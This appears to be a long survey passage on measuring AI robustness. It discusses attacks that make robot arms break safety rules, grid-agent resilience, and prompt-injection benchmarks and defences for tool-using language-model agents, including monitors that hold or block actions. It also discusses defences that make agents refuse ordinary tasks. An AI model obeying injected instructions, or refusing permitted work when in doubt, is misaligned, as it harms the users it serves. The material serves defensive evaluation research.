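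Attackers may also build up a perturbation gradually. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, limit how much a perturbation can change from one step to the next, and let that limit grow over time. They train a network to estimate the highest cost that an attacker could cause, and require this estimate to stay below the limit. (The training target printed in the paper takes the minimum over the actions an attacker could induce, which would estimate the lowest cost. This is probably a misprint, because the definition takes the maximum.)

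They report that their method cut cost by a factor of up to 190.77 and raised reward by a factor of up to 1.34. Such cost ratios are not very informative when the cost is close to zero. By the same calculation, one of Liu and colleagues' defences cut the Car-Run cost by a factor of more than 9,000, from 184.08 to 0.02. Reporting whether the cost stayed below its limit is more useful.

These attackers all falsify the agent's observations. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026) considers an adversary that changes what happens in the world. It also separates task success from safety, with one guarantee for regret and another for constraint violations.

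### Robots that break safety rules

Robot researchers usually report task success, the share of tasks the robot completes. In *ANNIE*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue against using it as the main measure of an attack. A robot may fail because its model is inaccurate, and a robot that stalls has failed without endangering anyone. An attack can also make a robot dangerous while it still finishes the task.

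They tested vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In their benchmark, attack success rate (ASR) means the share of runs in which the robot breaks a safety rule. They based the rules on ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work alongside people, and sorted violations into three levels:

- Critical: an arm holding a hazardous tool comes too close to a person.
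- Dangerous: the arm or its load moves too fast near a person, or the gripper lets go too early.
- Risky: the arm hits an object that it should not touch.

The attacker knows the robot's model and can alter every camera image. A separate network predicts which way to push the arm at each moment, and the attacker then computes an image change that produces that movement. Huang and colleagues attacked two models, Baku and ACT, on nine simulated tasks with 20 runs each. Four results show how far rule violations and task success can diverge:

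| Model and task | ASR | Task success lost |
|---|---|---|
| Baku, put an apple on a plate | 70% | 20% |
| ACT, cut an apple with a knife | 50% | 40% |
| ACT, take coffee | 30% | 100% |
| ACT, place a cup on a plate | 20% | 100% |

The attack on the cup task is the worst of the four when ranked by task success, and the attack on Baku is the mildest. Ranking by ASR reverses this order. The two measures have a correlation of about 0.48 across all 18 combinations of model and task, so task success provides some information about safety but is a poor substitute for measuring it.

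The paper's text gives average ASRs of 52% for critical, 67% for dangerous and 50% for risky tasks, but the detailed results average about 72%, 52% and 50%. With 20 runs, an ASR of 50% is compatible with a true rate between 27% and 73%. The published results also omit the violation rate without an attack, which Liu and colleagues' effectiveness metric subtracts. On ACT, pushing the arm in random directions gave an ASR of 10%, compared with 50% for the full attack, so most of the violations there were probably due to how the attacker directed the arm.

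Two further measures describe how noticeable an attack is. One of them, action consistency, is the angle between successive movements, so a low value means smooth motion, despite the name. It ranged from 0.01 to 0.24 for ACT and from 0.73 to 10.3 for Baku. Baku broke more rules, but its jerky movements would be easier to catch with a simple limit on acceleration.

Action deviation compares how far the attacked and original actions lie from the average action in the training data, so it can miss a change of direction. If the average action is near zero, a movement to the left may be just as far from it as the same movement to the right. A robot arm that carried a knife towards a person instead of towards an apple could therefore have a deviation of zero.

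Huang and colleagues also replayed attacked sequences on a real robot arm holding a knife. In 4 of 10 trials, the arm pointed the knife at a nearby person and approached them. Since these were replays, the trials don't show whether the attack would keep working as the robot's camera view changed with its movements.

Many benchmarks do not report safety separately. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) lists 17 benchmarks with their main measures. Eight include task success and four include ASR, but only one includes the safety violation rate, the share of runs with at least one violation. A few others count violations or costs in their own ways. Fifteen of the 17 run only in simulation.

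A safety violation rate counts a run with one light touch the same as a run with ten hard collisions. The usual collision rate counts collisions per step but still ignores their severity. The survey also lists a less common measure, how long an attack's effects last.

### Recovery in a power grid

How long a disruption lasts matters most in systems that run continuously. An electricity grid can absorb a short disturbance if the operator corrects it before power lines overload. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025) therefore separates robustness, the ability to keep performing under disturbance, from resilience, the ability to recover after performance has dropped.

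Their robustness measures include:

- the lost reward, Σ Rᵘₖ − Σ Rᵖₖ, where Rᵘₖ and Rᵖₖ are the rewards at step k without and with the disturbance
- the number of steps at which the agent's action changes, and how similar the new action is to the old one
- the number of steps before the grid fails
- the reward per action, since an agent may keep its reward only by intervening more often.

For resilience, let h_p be the time when the disturbance begins, h_min the time of the lowest reward after that, and h_max the time of the highest reward after h_min. Then

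degradation time = h_min − h_p
restoration time = h_max − h_min.

They also measure the area between the reward curves with and without the disturbance, and how closely the grid's state matches what it would have been without the disturbance.

They tested a trained agent on a simulated 14-node grid for 35 episodes, each lasting up to four weeks (8,064 five-minute steps). Three kinds of disturbance altered the agent's data but not the grid itself. The first imitated random sensor faults at five frequencies. The second, a gradient attack, changed readings by up to 10% at every step. The third was a learned attacker that chose when and how to interfere.

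| | Random faults | Gradient attack | Learned attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed actions per 1,000 steps | 6.1–33.7 | 1.7 | 53.4 |
| Drops in reward per 1,000 steps | 0.64–0.88 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Degradation time (steps) | 431–480 | 476 | 424 |
| Restoration time, reward (steps) | 393–527 | 467 | 518 |
| Restoration time, grid state (steps) | 288–339 | 452 | 1,057 |

The learned attacker reduced reward, survival time and reward per action to less than 30% of their normal levels. With the other disturbances, reward and survival time mostly stayed above 90% of normal. Yet the learned attacker caused the fewest drops in reward per 1,000 steps and the shortest degradation time, so it would look like the mildest disturbance on those two measures alone.

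Early failure probably explains part of this, as with the robot that crashes after 20 steps. Once a grid has failed, there are no further drops in reward to count. The formula for restoration time has a similar weakness. It gives a value even if the reward never returns to its normal level, because there is always a highest reward after the lowest one. The grid-state measure did show the damage, with a restoration time of 1,057 steps, or almost four days.

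Other measures gave odd results. The gradient attack raised the reward per action by more than 20%, because the agent intervened less often for nearly the same reward. As the probability of a new random fault at each step rose from 20% to 100%, the area between the reward curves rose and fell (47, 146, 55, 111 and 78 per 1,000 steps), so chance may account for much of the variation.

### When a person makes the final decision

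In the control room that Tjhay and colleagues describe, the agent recommends actions and a human dispatcher accepts or rejects them, but the experiments leave out the dispatcher. A bad recommendation does no harm if the dispatcher rejects it, so the outcome to measure is the joint decision of the agent and dispatcher.

Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Human Factors Reshape Adversarial Analysis in Human-AI Decision-Making Systems*, make this argument for decision support in general. They filtered a list of 9,275 papers on adversarial examples by keywords and by similarity to predefined topics, then checked the results by hand. They found only nine papers that dealt meaningfully with human factors. The automatic filtering may have missed some, but the share is clearly very small.

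In Fan, Zhang and Yuan's model, a person and an AI handle a series of tasks. The AI's answer becomes the final decision while the person's trust is above a threshold, and the person decides alone when trust is below it. Trust rises after good answers and falls after bad ones. An attack's score is the average error of the final decisions, including those the attack didn't target directly.

They assume that the AI is wrong on 20% of ordinary tasks and the person on 10%. If every attack makes the AI wrong and one bad answer is enough to lose the person's trust, their formulas give these error rates over ten tasks:

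| Tasks attacked | Wrong final decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| First | 19% |
| Last | 28% |
| First two | 19% |
| Last two | 27% |
| First and last, with trust back from the fifth task | 33% |

An attack on the first task slightly improves the joint decisions, because the person stops relying on an AI that is less accurate than they are. If the person were less accurate, the same loss of trust would make the joint decisions worse. The AI's own error rate doesn't measure either effect.

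In their simulations, two attacks in ten tasks did the most damage, and further attacks added nothing because the person had stopped listening to the AI. The best timing was one attack at the start and one at the end. This result depends on finely balanced settings. In the comparison of timings, trust starts at 0.8 and the threshold is 0.7. After each task, the new trust is 0.8 times the old trust plus 0.2 times a score, which is 0.3 after an attack and 0.7 otherwise. One attack gives

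0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70,

exactly the threshold, so the person keeps trusting the AI. A second attack in a row gives 0.62. Scores of 0.7 can then bring trust closer to 0.7 but never back to it.

The study had no human participants and assumes that the attacker can't deceive the person directly. It therefore supports measuring joint decisions over a whole series of tasks more strongly than it supports any particular number of attacks.

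### Limits and rankings

Separate measures make it harder for a good result on one to hide a bad result on another, but they often don't show which policy is best overall. On Drone-Run, the policy that Liu and colleagues trained against the cost-maximising attack had a clean reward of 263 and a cost of 13.5 under the reward-maximising attack. For the policy trained against the reward-maximising attack, the corresponding figures were 226 and 6.6. The first policy is the better choice if the cost limit is 15, but only the second is acceptable if the limit is 10.

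Someone has to choose that limit, because the experiments can't determine it. ISO/TS 15066 gives robot designers a starting point for distances and speeds, but no comparable source specifies how many days a grid should be allowed to take to recover. Tjhay and colleagues leave setting the thresholds for their measures to future work with decision-makers.

A limit on the average cost can also allow rare but severe safety violations. One defence on Car-Run had an average cost of 25.7 under the cost-maximising attack, with a standard deviation of 51.5. These figures would arise almost exactly if four of the five trained policies had no cost and the fifth had about 129. In that case, the training method would meet a limit of 30, but an operator who installed the fifth policy would get more than four times the permitted cost.

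## Utility and security scores for language-model agents

Researchers who test language-model agents also score task success and safety separately. An agent here is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools. It might search a user's inbox, open a file and then send a payment, choosing each step after reading the result of the last. Most of these tests concern prompt injection, in which text the agent reads contains instructions that its user did not give. The model receives the user's request and the outside text as one sequence of text, and it can't reliably distinguish which instructions to follow.

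Prompt injection needs to be scored differently from jailbreaking. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, point out that in a jailbreak the user is the attacker, so a refusal is a good result. In a prompt injection the user is innocent and still needs the task done, often using information from the document that contains the injected instruction. An agent that stops at the first suspicious sentence resists the attack but leaves the user's task unfinished.

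### AgentDojo and its three numbers

AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024, is the standard benchmark for this threat. It simulates four sets of applications (Banking, Slack, Travel and Workspace) and has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill or sending someone a summary of an article. In attacked runs, it pairs a user task with an attacker's goal and plants instructions for that goal in something the agent will read. The benchmark's code then checks the simulated accounts and inboxes to see which of the two the agent carried out, so the scores don't depend on a judge model, which can make errors.

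Three numbers come out of this:

- Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack. This is the agent's clean performance.
- Utility under attack is the share of attacked runs in which the agent still completes the user's task.
- The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked runs in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.

Papers that use the same benchmark can differ in how many attacked cases they count. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) used 629, while *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 949. The percentages in the second paper imply that 560 of its cases belong to Workspace, where attacks on the undefended model Llama-3.1-8B almost never worked (0.4%, against 27% in Banking). The model's overall attack success rate of 7.6% therefore depends heavily on the mix of cases. Eight extra attacker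 goals for each of the 40 Workspace tasks would exactly account for the 320-case difference between the papers. If that is the explanation, the same model's attack success rate would be about 11% on the smaller set.

Utility under attack and ASR can both be high, because an agent can do what the user asked and also what the attacker asked. An operator would mainly want to know how often the agent completes the task and resists the attack. Papers rarely give this figure, but the two published rates put limits on it. It can't be lower than utility under attack minus ASR, and it can't be higher than either utility under attack or 100% minus ASR. The last column of this table applies these limits to one of He and colleagues' tests, a strong attack on 40 of AgentDojo's pairs with the model Qwen3.6-27B as the agent:

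| Agent | Utility under attack | ASR | Task done and attack resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 97.5% | 70.0% | 27.5–30.0% |
| With SecOPD | 92.5% | 30.0% | 62.5–70.0% |
| With PIPETTE | 90.0% | 5.0% | 85.0–90.0% |

SecOPD and PIPETTE are defences that retrain the model. The undefended agent has higher utility under attack than an agent with either defence, although it carried out the attacker's goal in 70% of runs.

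### Low attack rates from agents that do almost nothing

An agent that ignores every request has an attack success rate (ASR) of zero, and some tested defences come close to producing such an agent. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) added data-stealing attacks to τ-bench, a benchmark of conversational tasks. With GPT-4o and no defence, the ASR was 56.1% and benign utility, the share of tasks completed when there is no attack, was 51.7%. A detector that screens tool outputs for injected instructions cut the ASR to 0%, but it also cut benign utility to 6.9%.

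The same kind of detector looks harmless on InjecAgent, an older benchmark that Bhagwatkar and colleagues criticise for having no utility measure at all. InjecAgent gives the agent tool results written in advance, so there is no task for the agent to finish and no way to see what a defence costs. The detector lowered GPT-4o's ASR there from 8.3% to 3.1%, which looks like a modest but free improvement. Of the five benchmarks compared in the survey *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), InjecAgent is the only one that reports ASR without utility. (This is a different team from the Wang and colleagues of *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning*.)

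Bhagwatkar and colleagues found two faults in how AgentDojo measures utility. In some tasks, the injected text replaces information that the agent needs, such as the amounts on a bill, so the agent fails even if it ignores the injection. Other checks are too strict. For example, one requires the recipient's inbox to contain exactly one new message, so an agent that sends the right summary and then a second message gets no credit. After repairs, the undefended GPT-4o agent's utility under attack rose from 60.9% to 72.2%. The looser checks are right for measuring utility, but they also give credit to some runs in which the attack had side effects, so the repaired figure is even harder to interpret without the attack success rate.

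Agent Security Bench, another widely used benchmark, had worse faults. Its code added the attacker's tools to the agent's selection whether or not the agent had chosen them, and counted any use of these tools as a successful attack. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues let the agent choose from the full set of tools, the attack success rate fell from 73.6% to 9.25%. The utility score was also unreliable because it only measured whether the agent had called certain tools, in any order. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model got a perfect score by calling every tool available. Bhagwatkar and colleagues recommend against using InjecAgent or Agent Security Bench results in future evaluations, although several papers from 2026 still use them.

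They have a stake in this because they also propose a defence, the Sanitizer, and report that it saturates the existing benchmarks. The Sanitizer is a second language model that rewrites each tool result to remove suspicious instructions. On AgentDojo it reduced GPT-4o's ASR from 57.7% to 0% and raised utility under attack from 50.0% to 69.2%, but benign utility fell from 83.0% to 74.1%. They examined nine tasks on which benign utility had dropped in at least two of three runs, and attributed two of the failures to the Sanitizer and seven to unrelated mistakes by the agent. This is not very convincing, since unrelated mistakes should also happen without the Sanitizer, so they should produce about as many gains as losses. However, each of the two benign utility figures has an uncertainty of more than five points, so the true loss could be much smaller than nine points.

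### Defences compared on AgentDojo

Hempel and colleagues compared their own defence, Kairos, with five others on AgentDojo, using the model GPT-4.1 as the agent. Two of the others only change the wording of what the model reads. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text, and spotlighting marks the outside text as data. A third is a detector like the one above. Progent restricts which tools the agent may call, under a policy that a language model derives from the user's task. CaMeL turns the user's request into a fixed program before the agent reads anything untrusted, and enforces rules about where data may go. These are the results, in %:

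| Defence | ASR | Utility under attack | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0 | 59.8 | 82.7 |
| Spotlighting | 49.2 | 54.2 | 81.7 |
| Prompt sandwiching | 44.6 | 63.7 | 87.6 |
| Detector | 9.5 | 24.0 | 40.1 |
| Progent | 11.5 | 57.6 | 78.2 |
| CaMeL | 0.2 | 40.7 | 38.0 |
| Kairos | 2.7 | 69.5 | 85.1 |

Kairos puts a monitor between the agent and everything outside it, such as the user's files and the network. Each action that would have an effect there goes through these steps:

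1. The monitor refuses the action if it breaks an explicit rule.
2. It releases the action if the values that steer it, such as the recipient of a payment, come from a trusted source like the user's request, and if the data involved may go to that destination.
3. It holds any other action where possible, and the agent carries on with a provisional copy of the files or a stand-in reply.
4. Before a held action becomes irreversible, a second language model reads the user's request and the record of what has happened so far, and decides whether to release or discard it.

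Hempel and colleagues also tested a strict version that refuses every action it would otherwise have held. This version brought no measurable gain in security, since any change in the attack success rate was within the variation of a single run. It roughly halved both benign utility, from 85.1% to 42.7%, and utility under attack, from 69.5% to 34.7%.

Kairos's utility under attack is higher than the undefended agent's. An undefended agent that follows an injected instruction often abandons the user's task, while Kairos sends the agent a message that the action was withheld and the rest of the request still stands. Kairos also has higher benign utility, 85.1% against 82.7%, but the difference is only about two of the 97 tasks, and Hempel and colleagues ran each configuration once. These results show no visible loss of clean performance, but they are too weak to establish an improvement. Because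 AgentDojo's tools are simulated, the team connected Kairos to them through an adapter. The results therefore test its decisions about actions but not its ability to catch every action of a real program.

Figures for one defence can differ widely between studies. Hempel and colleagues found that CaMeL reduced an agent's benign utility by 45 points. A separate study by He and colleagues, which also tested CaMeL on AgentDojo but with the much smaller model Qwen3-4B, found a loss of only 4 points (from 61.9% to 57.7%). The two studies used different agents and may have used different implementations of CaMeL. Hempel and colleagues also enforced CaMeL's security rules with nobody available to approve a blocked action, which probably made the loss larger than it would be with an attentive user. It is therefore best to compare defences within a single study, even though the inventors of one of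 the defences usually ran it.

### Retrained models

PIPETTE, He and colleagues' defence, changes the model itself. An automated attacker collects injections that work against the model, with a reward for finding new kinds, and the team then trains the model to resist them. They trained on one benchmark, AgentDyn, and tested on others. These are averages over five fixed attacks on AgentDojo with Qwen3-4B, again from the inventors' own tests and in %:

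| Defence | ASR | Utility under attack | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3 | 44.5 | 61.9 |
| PromptGuard | 10.3 | 25.5 | 63.9 |
| PIGuard | 3.3 | 33.8 | 63.9 |
| CaMeL | 1.7 | 37.1 | 57.7 |
| PIPETTE | 0.5 | 57.9 | 65.0 |

PromptGuard and PIGuard are detectors that discard the whole tool result if they flag it. Neither lowered benign utility, so a study that didn't measure utility under attack would have found that they caused no loss of utility. Under one of the five attacks, PromptGuard had an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.24%, but the agent completed only 16.2% of the users' tasks because the discarded text included information the agent needed. With PIPETTE, the agent completed 58.1% of the tasks under the same attack, with an ASR of 1.4%.

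He et al. trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same collection of attacks in three ways, with different effects on benign utility. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered it from 40.2% to 29.9%, and reinforcement learning that scored only the outcome of each run lowered it to 35.1%. They suspect that a single score for a whole run doesn't identify which step went wrong, so the model may learn to give up whenever a text looks suspicious. Their method also scores individual words and tool calls by comparing the probabilities the model assigns them when told to ignore the injection and when told to follow it. With these added scores, benign utility was 41.2%.

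Benign utility on an agent benchmark measures performance only on the kinds of task in that benchmark. In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested SecAlign, a training-based defence that competes with their own, and found that it mostly reduced utility on agent benchmarks little or not at all. They also tested a SecAlign-defended version of the 70-billion-parameter model Llama-3.3 on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning. The defended model scored 68.6% when asked the questions directly, about the same as the undefended model. When five worked examples preceded each question, it scored 16.1%, against 56.3% for the undefended model. Shilov and colleagues suggest that training on single, isolated requests had made the model worse at handling anything else. A hardened model's utility on other work could therefore fall far more than its agent scores indicate.

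All the ASRs in the two tables above come from fixed attacks, and they can rise sharply when an attacker adapts to the defence. In Shilov and colleagues' tests, the ASR for GPT-OSS-20B with SecAlign rose from 0% to as much as 85%.

### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

Most AgentDojo tasks are clear from the user's request alone. This favours defences that keep outside text from influencing the agent's plan. Real requests are often less complete. For example, a user who asks an agent to "set up this program by following its README file" has authorised it to act on instructions in a document. Wang and colleagues surveyed 41 papers on defences and concluded that 34 of the defences can't handle tasks of this kind. They based the count on a reading of each design, and it seems to include some defences that could handle these tasks with a person's help.

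The team then built a benchmark of such tasks, AgentPI, in which the agent has to choose a tool, fill in a value, follow an if-then rule, make a calculation or carry out instructions based on what it finds. They tested eight defences with GPT-4o-mini. Progent almost eliminated some types of attack, but the agent completed fewer than 30% of tasks when nobody attacked it. The agent also took 21% less time than it did without a defence, which Wang and colleagues attribute to early refusals. A shorter running time may therefore mean that a defence is stopping the agent from doing its tasks. The survey's own table lists Progent among seven defences able to handle such tasks, so judging Progent by its design did not show how much it would reduce task completion.

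AgentDyn, the benchmark on which He and colleagues trained PIPETTE, gives a similar picture. It has 60 open-ended tasks, and the agent has to keep planning as it uncovers information. Hempel and colleagues ran Kairos on it with GPT-4o and took the other figures, all in %, from AgentDyn's own publication:

| Defence | ASR | Utility under attack | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.8 | 55.5 | 53.3 |
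| Spotlighting | 27.6 | 52.2 | 55.0 |
| Prompt sandwiching | 31.2 | 56.1 | 63.3 |
| Detector | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Progent | 1.7 | 5.8 | 6.7 |
| Kairos | 1.7 | 37.1 | 51.7 |

The detector and Progent have very low attack success rates on AgentDyn because the agent hardly does anything when either is in place. On AgentDojo, Progent reduced benign utility by less than five points. The two tests used different models as agents, but that can't explain much of the difference in utility loss, since the undefended GPT-4o agent completes more than half of AgentDyn's tasks.

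Kairos kept nearly all of its benign utility on AgentDyn but lost 18 points of utility under attack. Hempel and colleagues attribute this loss to held actions that later steps depended on. Tasks kept 90% of their utility when they had to continue past one held action and 62% when they had to continue past two or more. This is more likely to happen in longer tasks, so benchmarks with short tasks will probably understate the loss.

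None of these defences can determine with certainty where a user's permission ends. If the user tells the agent to follow a document, an instruction in that document may be what the user wanted or an abuse of their trust. A stricter defence blocks more of the abuses but also refuses more of the instructions the user wanted followed. In the AgentPI tests, defences were also much better at stopping tool calls the user hadn't authorised than at detecting when false information had led the agent to misuse an authorised one.

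### Adding utility and security

With three numbers for each defence, it is tempting to combine them into one. The score in *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* is a sum:

trade-off = utility under attack + (100 − ASR).

An agent that does nothing completes no user tasks and carries out no attacks, so it scores 0 + 100 = 100. On AgentDojo's Banking tasks, the undefended Llama-3.1-8B agent completed 29.17% of tasks under attack and had an attack success rate (ASR) of 27.08%, so it scored 29.17 + 72.92 = 102.09. An agent that does some useful work but often obeys attackers can therefore score about the same as one that is switched off. An agent that completed every user task and also carried out every attacker's goal would score 100 + 0 = 100.

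The sum also ignores benign utility. The paper's fine-tuning method trains a model on explanations of its own failures. With Qwen3-8B, it cut the ASR from 17.0% to 1.1%, but benign utility fell from 60.8% to 51.6%. The trade-off score rose from 133.5 to 145.6, which suggests that the defence was a clear success. That may be fair if attacks are common, but the score doesn't count the nine-point loss in utility when there is no attack.

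### Multiplying utility and security

Hempel and colleagues use net resilient performance (NRP), a product that they take from earlier work:

NRP = benign utility × (1 − ASR).

Under the product, an agent that does nothing scores 0, which fixes the most obvious problem with the sum. An agent that always obeys attackers also scores 0, however much it does for its user. But the choice of utility measure matters as much as the choice between a sum and a product. The next table gives both scores for the AgentDojo results with GPT-4.1, along with a version of the product that uses utility under attack. Only the NRP column is published, and the other two are calculated from the published rates.

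| Defence | Sum | NRP | Product with utility under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that does nothing | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| None | 112.8 | 43.8 | 31.7 |
| Spotlighting | 105.0 | 41.5 | 27.5 |
| Prompt sandwiching | 119.1 | 48.5 | 35.3 |
| Detector | 114.5 | 36.3 | 21.7 |
| Progent | 146.1 | 69.2 | 51.0 |
| CaMeL | 140.5 | 37.9 | 40.6 |
| Kairos | 166.8 | 82.8 | 67.6 |

Kairos ranks first and Progent second on all three scores. CaMeL ranks below no defence on NRP but clearly above it on the other two, because it lowers benign utility by 45 points and utility under attack by only 19. The second drop is smaller because the undefended agent already does worse under attack. Which score is more relevant depends on how often attacks occur.

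On AgentDyn, Kairos has the highest NRP at 50.8, followed by prompt sandwiching at 43.6. The same change to utility under attack removes this lead, with sandwiching scoring 38.6, spotlighting 37.8 and Kairos 36.5. These differences are too small to rank the three, especially with a single run of Kairos, but the claim that Kairos has the best trade-off on this benchmark depends on which utility the formula uses.

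A defence can have a high NRP despite a large loss of utility under attack. Under one attack, the agent completed 16.2% of tasks with PromptGuard and 58.1% with PIPETTE, yet their NRPs are almost the same, at 63.8 and 64.0. A defence could even shut the agent down whenever it met an injection and still keep a high NRP. Anyone able to put text in front of the agent could then stop it from working. Wang and colleagues' survey found that none of the 41 defences protects against attacks on availability, and NRP gives developers no reason to build one that does.

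Because NRP multiplies utility by the share of attacks that fail, it also changes little when an already low ASR falls further. If Kairos's ASR on AgentDojo fell from 2.7% to CaMeL's 0.2%, its NRP would rise from 82.8 to 84.9. A gain of 2.2 points in benign utility, or about two more tasks completed, would have the same effect. Against an attacker who can try repeatedly, the more than tenfold drop in ASR would matter much more than that gain in utility. NRP gives equal weight only to proportional changes in utility and in the share of attacks that fail, though Hempel and colleagues describe it as weighting attack success and utility equally.

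The sum and the product, like the ASR, don't measure how much harm a successful attack does. The successful attacks in Kairos's AgentDojo results with GPT-4.1 were all in the Slack and Travel suites, with none in Banking or Workspace. An NRP of 82.8 doesn't show this breakdown, which would matter to an operator whose agent handles payments.

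## Why robust training lowers clean performance, and whether it must

In many of the comparisons so far, defences lowered clean performance, whether measured as a robot's return or as the share of tasks a tool-using agent completed. Some of this loss may be unavoidable, and some may come from current methods of robust training. Researchers first debated this distinction in work on image classification.

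### Features that are useful but easy to attack

Many robust models come from adversarial training. At each update, the trainer searches for the perturbation within the budget that raises the model's loss the most, then adjusts the model to reduce its loss on the perturbed input. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy only when training data was scarce, mainly on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. With more data, adversarially trained models had lower clean accuracy than ordinarily trained ones.

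"Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy" explains the loss of clean accuracy with an artificial task in which a model has to guess a label y that is either +1 or −1. The model receives one strong feature, which equals y 95% of the time, and d weak features. Each weak feature is a random number with mean ηy and standard deviation 1.

With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero and its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. A model that uses this average has higher clean accuracy than one that uses the strong feature.

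An attacker who can shift every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06, hardly affects the strong feature but can move the mean of every weak feature from 0.03 to −0.03 (or the reverse). The average of the weak features is then wrong 99.9% of the time, while the strong feature is still right 95% of the time.

No other model can avoid this conflict, because the attack makes the weak features look like those of the opposite class. An attacked input with a correct strong feature then looks just like a clean input of the opposite class with an incorrect one. Such clean inputs make up 5% of all clean inputs, so a model with 99% clean accuracy can get at most a fifth of them wrong, and therefore at most a fifth of the attacked look-alikes right. The look-alikes make up 95% of attacked inputs, which limits adversarial accuracy to 19%. For a model with 96% clean accuracy, the limit is 76%. More data wouldn't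 help, because the limit comes from the task itself.

Tsipras and colleagues also looked for this pattern in MNIST, using linear classifiers. As they let a classifier use more of the weakly informative features, its clean accuracy rose and its robustness fell.

### Distances between classes of pictures

The two classes overlap in the artificial task. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argued in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that classes of real pictures don't, so robustness need not lower clean accuracy. They defined the distance between two pictures as the largest difference at any one pixel and searched four datasets for the closest pairs with different labels. On CIFAR-10, the closest pair of training pictures was 0.212 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, almost seven times the usual perturbation budget of 0.031. The closest pairs in the other three datasets were at least three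 times the budget apart, excluding a few duplicates and very noisy pictures.

If every two classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier can be perfectly accurate and robust to any perturbation smaller than r by assigning each input to the nearest class. A perturbed input is still less than r from its own class and more than r from any other.

The distances are weaker evidence than they seem, because two pictures count as far apart if they differ strongly at a single pixel. Data from the artificial task would pass the same test, even though no model can be both accurate and robust on that task. In a sample of 50,000 inputs, the closest pair would almost certainly be more than 3 apart, or 50 times the attacker's budget. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't guarantee perfect results on new pictures.

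Their training experiments are better evidence that current methods cause part of the loss. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network correctly classified 99.8% of its training images but only 83.5% of the test images, while an undefended network classified 93.8% of the test images correctly. Under attack, the adversarially trained network's accuracy was about 93% on the training images and 44% on the test images. Its accuracy and robustness on the training images did not fully generalize to new ones.

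Dropout, a standard remedy that switches off random parts of a network during training, reduced the problem. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, it raised one robust method's clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and its adversarial accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. The undefended network with dropout reached 96.7% clean accuracy, so a smaller loss remained. On MNIST, adversarial training slightly raised clean accuracy, from 99.2% to 99.3%.

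These results date from 2020. *VanillaBench* compared defended CIFAR-10 models in 2026, and the best clean accuracy among them matched that of the undefended network from 2020. But these models are still far from the perfect classifier that may exist. Each failed on more than a third of the pictures under attack, although the attacks were stronger than those Yang and colleagues used.

### A decision with a real conflict

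A single decision can show a conflict between clean and robust performance that no training method can remove. Suppose a controller should open valve A in one state and valve B in another. The two states are equally common, and an attacker can make either look like the other. Opening the right valve earns a reward of 1, opening the wrong valve earns −5, and shutting the pump down earns 0.4 in both states.

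| Policy | Return without attack | Return under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Open the valve that fits the observed state | 1 | −5 |
| Shut the pump down | 0.4 | 0.4 |

No policy can guarantee more than 0.4 under attack. The attacker could always show state A, which would make the observation uninformative. Either valve would then be right half the time, for an average return of −2. The most robust policy must therefore lose 0.6 of clean return.

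The controller can also mix the two policies, opening the matching valve with probability q and shutting down otherwise. Its expected return is then 0.4 + 0.6q without an attack and 0.4 − 5.4q under attack, so each gain of 0.1 in clean return lowers the return under attack by 0.9. These mixtures form the Pareto frontier, the set of policies for which no alternative is better on one measure without being worse on the other.

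Larger tasks need an algorithm to find the frontier. *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes* (Xu and Mannor, 2006) studies policies for environments whose parameters are not exactly known, which is a different threat from false observations. When only the rewards are uncertain, its method computes the whole frontier by linear programming. When the transition probabilities are also uncertain, the best compromise may depend on past events as well as the current state, and finding it is generally intractable.

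### When one policy is best with and without attack

*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reached the opposite conclusion by adding the assumption that every state the attacker can show in place of the true state has the same best action as the true state. The best action is the one with the highest Q*(s, a), the return from taking action a in state s and then acting optimally, with no attacker.

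Under this assumption, the best clean policy is also the best policy under attack. False observations never change its actions, so an attack does not reduce its reward. No other policy can do better under attack, because some policy could take the same actions without an attacker, and no policy gets a higher reward without an attacker than the best clean policy.

The valve task violates the assumption because its two states look alike under attack but need different valves. Li and colleagues prove that all such exceptions lie close to states where two actions tie for best or where Q* is discontinuous. They estimate that the exceptions take up a volume of about ε^d, where d is the number of dimensions of the state. This would be practically zero for an image with thousands of pixels.

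This estimate seems far too low for many tasks. Ties usually form a boundary between regions where different actions are best, and the volume within ε of a boundary shrinks in proportion to ε. Suppose a car should pass an obstacle on the left if it is left of the lane's centre and on the right otherwise. If its position varies over a 2 m range and an attacker can shift the reading by 5 cm in either direction, the attacker can change the best action in 5% of positions. That share stays the same however many other variables the state includes.

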